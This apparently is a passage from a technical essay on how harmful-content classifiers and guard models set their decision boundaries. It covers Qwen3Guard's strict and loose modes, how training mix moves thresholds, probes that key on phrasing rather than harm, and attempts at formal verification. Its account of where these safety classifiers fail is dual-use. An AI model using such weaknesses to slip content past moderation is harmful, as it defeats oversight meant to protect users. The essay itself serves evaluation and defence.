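If someone repeated the chinchilla experiment with a text classifier, training it only on steps 1 and 9 of the work series (reasoned criticism and open threats), a boundary anywhere between the two would fit the training data perfectly. The step at which the label changed would depend on what the underlying language model had already learned and on accidents of wording, such as the first mention of injury at step 7.

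Those might act as rough landmarks, but a policy need not follow them. One operator may ban insults to someone's intelligence (step 5), while another bans only violent messages (step 7 onwards). To get either boundary, a developer must supply examples labelled according to that policy, and the operator must then choose a threshold.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much a classifier's score can depend on the choice of policy. On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as unsafe, and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark the order is reversed, with 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

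The model's reported average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each one. The average would be 86.2 with strict mode throughout or 86.3 with loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, a moderator with no choice of modes. Nearly four points of the reported average therefore come from choosing the boundary for each benchmark after seeing the results.

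The mix of training examples also moves the boundary. The Qwen team found that, compared with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, doubling the share of safe ones made a model more permissive, so that some borderline items changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Probability theory predicts this. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, *d*, the raw lead for "unsafe" over "safe", is

*d* = ln[P(text | unsafe) / P(text | safe)] + ln(number of unsafe examples / number of safe examples).

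Here P(text | unsafe) is how common such a text is among unsafe examples. Doubling the number of safe examples does not change the first term but subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, from the second. In the work series, where *d* rises by 1.7 per step, the crossover would move by 0.69/1.7, or about 0.4 of a step, from 5.5 to 5.9, even though the messages and people's opinions of them had not changed. An operator could cancel the shift by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to one third, although a real classifier would follow the formula only roughly.

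### Where "controversial" comes from

The Qwen team used this effect to create its middle label, because the training data contained few examples that people had marked as controversial. The procedure had four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones.
3. Have both models label half B, and mark an item "controversial" if they disagree.
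4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped to correct errors in the labels.

The report contradicts itself about how extra safe examples affect a model. It first says that they make a model more permissive. A few lines later, it says that the "strict" model had extra safe examples and the "loose" one extra unsafe examples, and that the strict model "consequently" tends to output "unsafe". The formula supports the first statement, so the descriptions of the two models are probably swapped. The controversial labels would be the same either way, because they depend only on whether the models' outputs differ.

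A more serious problem is that the "controversial" label is meant for debatable content, but the procedure finds items whose label depends on the training mix. People will disagree about some of these items, while others may just be unlike anything in the training data.

The mix also determines how many items become controversial. In the work series, ratios of two to one in each direction would give the two models crossovers of about 5.1 and 5.9. No step falls between them, so a model that followed the formula exactly would produce no controversial messages. With ratios of four to one, the crossovers would be about 4.7 and 6.3, and all messages at steps 5 and 6 would become controversial. The Qwen team adjusted its ratios on validation data but doesn't report them.

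### One path across a surface

Even with the policy, training data and threshold fixed, the crossover point describes only one series. Suppose that a classifier's *d* depends on severity, *s*, which runs from 1 to 9 as in the work series, and on how alarming the individual words are out of context, *v*, which runs from 0 to 4:

*d* = 1.2*s* + *v* − 8.85.

The threshold is 0.5, so the label changes where *d* is 0. Three series could have exactly the same severity at every step and still cross the boundary in different places:

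| Series | Alarming vocabulary | Crossover | Label changes between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 at every step | 7.4 | Steps 7 and 8 |
| Main | Rises steadily from 0 to 4 | 5.5 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| Alarming | 3 at every step | 4.9 | Steps 4 and 5 |

An experimenter who ran only the main series would report a crossover of 5.5 and a slope of 1.7. Both numbers are correct for that series, but vocabulary accounts for 0.5 of the slope, and the crossovers of the other two series differ from each other by 2.5 steps. The decision boundary is the whole line 1.2*s* + *v* = 8.85, and each series crosses it at only one point.

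With two features, two well-chosen series would be enough to draw that line. A flat boundary that depended on 50 features would take 50 series. A curved boundary would need more, and a real classifier's internal state has thousands of dimensions.

Speech boundaries are also surfaces, and the familiar figure of 20 milliseconds of voice onset time is one point on a surface. In an experiment that Kuhl describes, the boundary between /ba/ and /pa/ was at a voice onset time of about 25 milliseconds when the first formant's transition was short (25 milliseconds) and about 45 when it was long (85 milliseconds). Infants two to three months old were sensitive to the same shift. Kuhl and Padden also point out that breath noise and low-frequency energy change along with voice onset time in the standard synthetic series. But speech researchers have spent decades identifying the cues that matter for a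 given pair of consonants, and nobody has a comparable list for harmful text.

### When phrasing stands in for harm

A classifier could produce a clean identification curve without responding to severity if it responded to some other feature that rose with severity. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious prompts can depend heavily on such features. They trained a simple classifier to separate a collection of malicious prompts from a collection of harmless ones, using the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, usually from the last layer.

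The probes were right on more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections. They recognized between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, depending on the model and the training data.

Random guessing would have recognized about half of the malicious prompts, so these probes had learned something that led to wrong classifications. One possible explanation is the form of the prompts. The malicious training prompts were mostly questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions, as were the malicious prompts in the two new collections. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions as harmless would misclassify most of the new malicious prompts.

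Wang and colleagues then tested directly how phrasing affected the probes. GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the phrasing kept from the malicious prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the change in phrasing must have caused most of the increase.

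Alarming words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on new prompts from the collections it was trained on. This shows that a classifier can pass the usual test by counting words, but not that the probes did so.

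The experiments are good evidence about probes trained on collections that differ in style as well as harm. They don't show that the models' internal states lack a better signal, or that a guard model trained on a large, varied dataset has the same weakness. Cao and colleagues' probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well on unfamiliar collections. A probe can do this even when its cutoff is in entirely the wrong place.

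Developers can reduce the problem by choosing suitable training examples. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with similarly structured safe ones, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a cake, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a sign of harm. But the model can still classify that pair correctly from the word "bomb" alone. To teach it that an alarming word doesn't always indicate harm, developers also need pairs that keep the word and change what the request is about.

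### Mapping a larger part of the boundary

Two recent methods try to cover more than a single path. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which its two likeliest outputs are equally probable. For a prompt *x* with likeliest outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, they calculate

Φ(*x*) = [ln P(*y*₁ | *x*) − ln P(*y*₂ | *x*)]².

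Φ is zero on the boundary and grows as the model's preference for one output becomes stronger. A model can produce far too many outputs to check them all, so Φ is estimated by drawing *K* outputs at random and comparing the two most probable ones in the sample. The derived limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving the limit takes four times as many samples.

The limit holds only with a certain probability, which depends on how likely the most probable output is to appear in the sample. This is not a problem for a one-word verdict, but it can be for a longer reply. If the most probable reply is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003. A set of 2,500 samples would miss it about 94% of the time, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

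The method was also imprecise in practice. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, 10,000 samples gave an error in Φ below 64 with 90% confidence, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples. Because Φ is the square of the gap between the two log probabilities, an error of 64 could make a prompt exactly on the boundary appear to have a gap of 8. Its most likely output would seem about 3,000 times as probable as the second most likely.

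This sampling is unnecessary for a guard model with a one-word verdict. The only outputs are "safe" and "unsafe", and the difference between their log probabilities is *d*, so Φ is *d*². If the guard model writes out its reasoning first, Φ measures the wrong thing, because the two most likely outputs might differ by a few words of reasoning and both end in "unsafe". An experimenter would have to add up the probabilities of all outputs that lead to each verdict.

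The map remains attractive because it could show an operator which kinds of prompt lie near the boundary. Liang and colleagues reduce the prompts' internal states to two dimensions, plot Φ for each prompt and interpolate between them. But the limit on the error applies only to the plotted prompts. Liang and colleagues warn that the map may be invalid where there are few prompts, and some of those areas have values well below zero, which is impossible because Φ is a square.

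### Proving that a whole region is flagged

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) look for a mathematical guarantee that covers every point in a region. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 10,000 toxic statements through each. For each classifier, they then drew a box around the final internal states, using the lowest and highest value in each direction.

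Since *d* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, it is lowest at the corner of the box where each number with a positive weight has its lowest value and each number with a negative weight has its highest. If *d* at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every state in the box. The proof is exact and holds whatever path leads to a state.

No box passed for any of the three classifiers at either threshold tested, whether the method used one large box or several smaller ones. Each classifier had already given some of the toxic statements very low scores, between 0.002 and 0.070, and a box drawn around every statement must fail because it includes those misses. The result is therefore less surprising than it sounds when Kezins and colleagues describe it as mathematical proof of safety holes.

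Even without such misses, a box might fail at a corner that no real text comes near. Suppose 100 numbers vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and each has a weight of 1. Their sum is −100 at the worst corner, but for a real text it would usually be within about 12 of zero.

Even if the Llama classifier, the largest, had passed, the guarantee would have covered only its single box, which contained just 23% of the toxic statements that the researchers had held back for testing.

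Their second approach replaces the boxes with bell curves in many dimensions (Gaussian distributions), fitted to the same internal states. They then calculate how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with each classifier's results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless statements:

| Classifier | Threshold | Calculated coverage | Toxic statements flagged | Harmless statements flagged |
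|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

The calculated coverage is a poor guide to what the classifiers did. The Llama classifier caught every toxic statement in the test but has 80% coverage, while GPT-2 missed 15 and has 90%. This is probably because the bell curves don't fit the internal states well. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified version that ignores correlations between the numbers in those states. BERT's coverage also rounds to 100%, even though some known toxic statements scored below 0.13.

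The lower thresholds improve coverage but also produce more false positives, which the coverage figure does not include. At a threshold of 0.15, the GPT-2 classifier flagged 83 of the 100 harmless statements.

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches check only the classifier's last step, from the final internal state to the score. The proofs can't show that a new toxic text will produce a state inside the region, and they don't cover kinds of harm missing from the examples. Researchers also can't turn a failing point back into a text and ask people whether it is harmful. An identification test covers far less, but every point on its curve comes from messages that people can read and judge.

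### Crossing several series

The experimenter can recover some of what the method misses by running several series that vary more than one feature. In the speech study *Evaluation and integration of acoustic features in speech perception* (1980), listeners named syllables in which voice onset time and the formant transitions varied independently. Voice onset time separated /b/ from /p/, but it also strongly affected whether people heard one of those two or a /d/ or /t/, which a single series from /b/ to /p/ could not have revealed.

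For the work series, the experimenter could write every message with three levels of alarming vocabulary. Nine steps, three levels and 20 settings make 540 messages. The judges would need to confirm that changing the vocabulary doesn't change the severity, since a more violent word can make a message worse as well as more conspicuous. The experimenter then fits

*d* = *a* + *bs* + *cv* + *esv*.

If *e* is close to zero, one unit of alarming vocabulary has the same effect as *c*/*b* steps of severity. For the classifier in the earlier example, that is 1/1.2, or about 0.8 of a step. If *e* is clearly different from zero, vocabulary matters more at some levels of severity than at others.

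The method measures only the features that someone thought to vary, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature. Five features at three levels each, with nine steps and 20 settings, would require 43,740 messages. A classifier could label them all quickly, but people couldn't check them. Varying one feature at a time would require only 1,980 messages but would miss any effect that depends on two features together.

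Repeating the same test takes less work and may be more useful, because developers retrain classifiers often and a small change in the data can move the boundary. Suppose an experimenter runs the main series before and after retraining and calculates how far the crossover moved in each of the 20 versions. If these shifts have a standard deviation of half a step, their average has a standard error of about 0.11 steps, which is small enough to detect the 0.4-step shift that doubling the safe examples would cause.

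Rerunning the plain and alarming series too would help identify what changed. Doubling the safe examples lowers *d* by 0.69 everywhere, so in the example the crossover would move later in all three series, by about 0.6 of a step in the plain and alarming ones and 0.4 in the main one. If retraining instead raised the weight on vocabulary from 1 to 1.5, the plain crossover would stay at 7.4 while the alarming one moved from 4.9 to 3.6. The operator could undo the first change by resetting the threshold, but undoing the second would require different training data.

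These comparisons are valid only if the test messages stay out of the training data. Otherwise the classifier could learn the labels of those messages without moving its boundary for similar ones. Adding a few new settings at each run and testing both the old and new classifiers on them would help reveal this.
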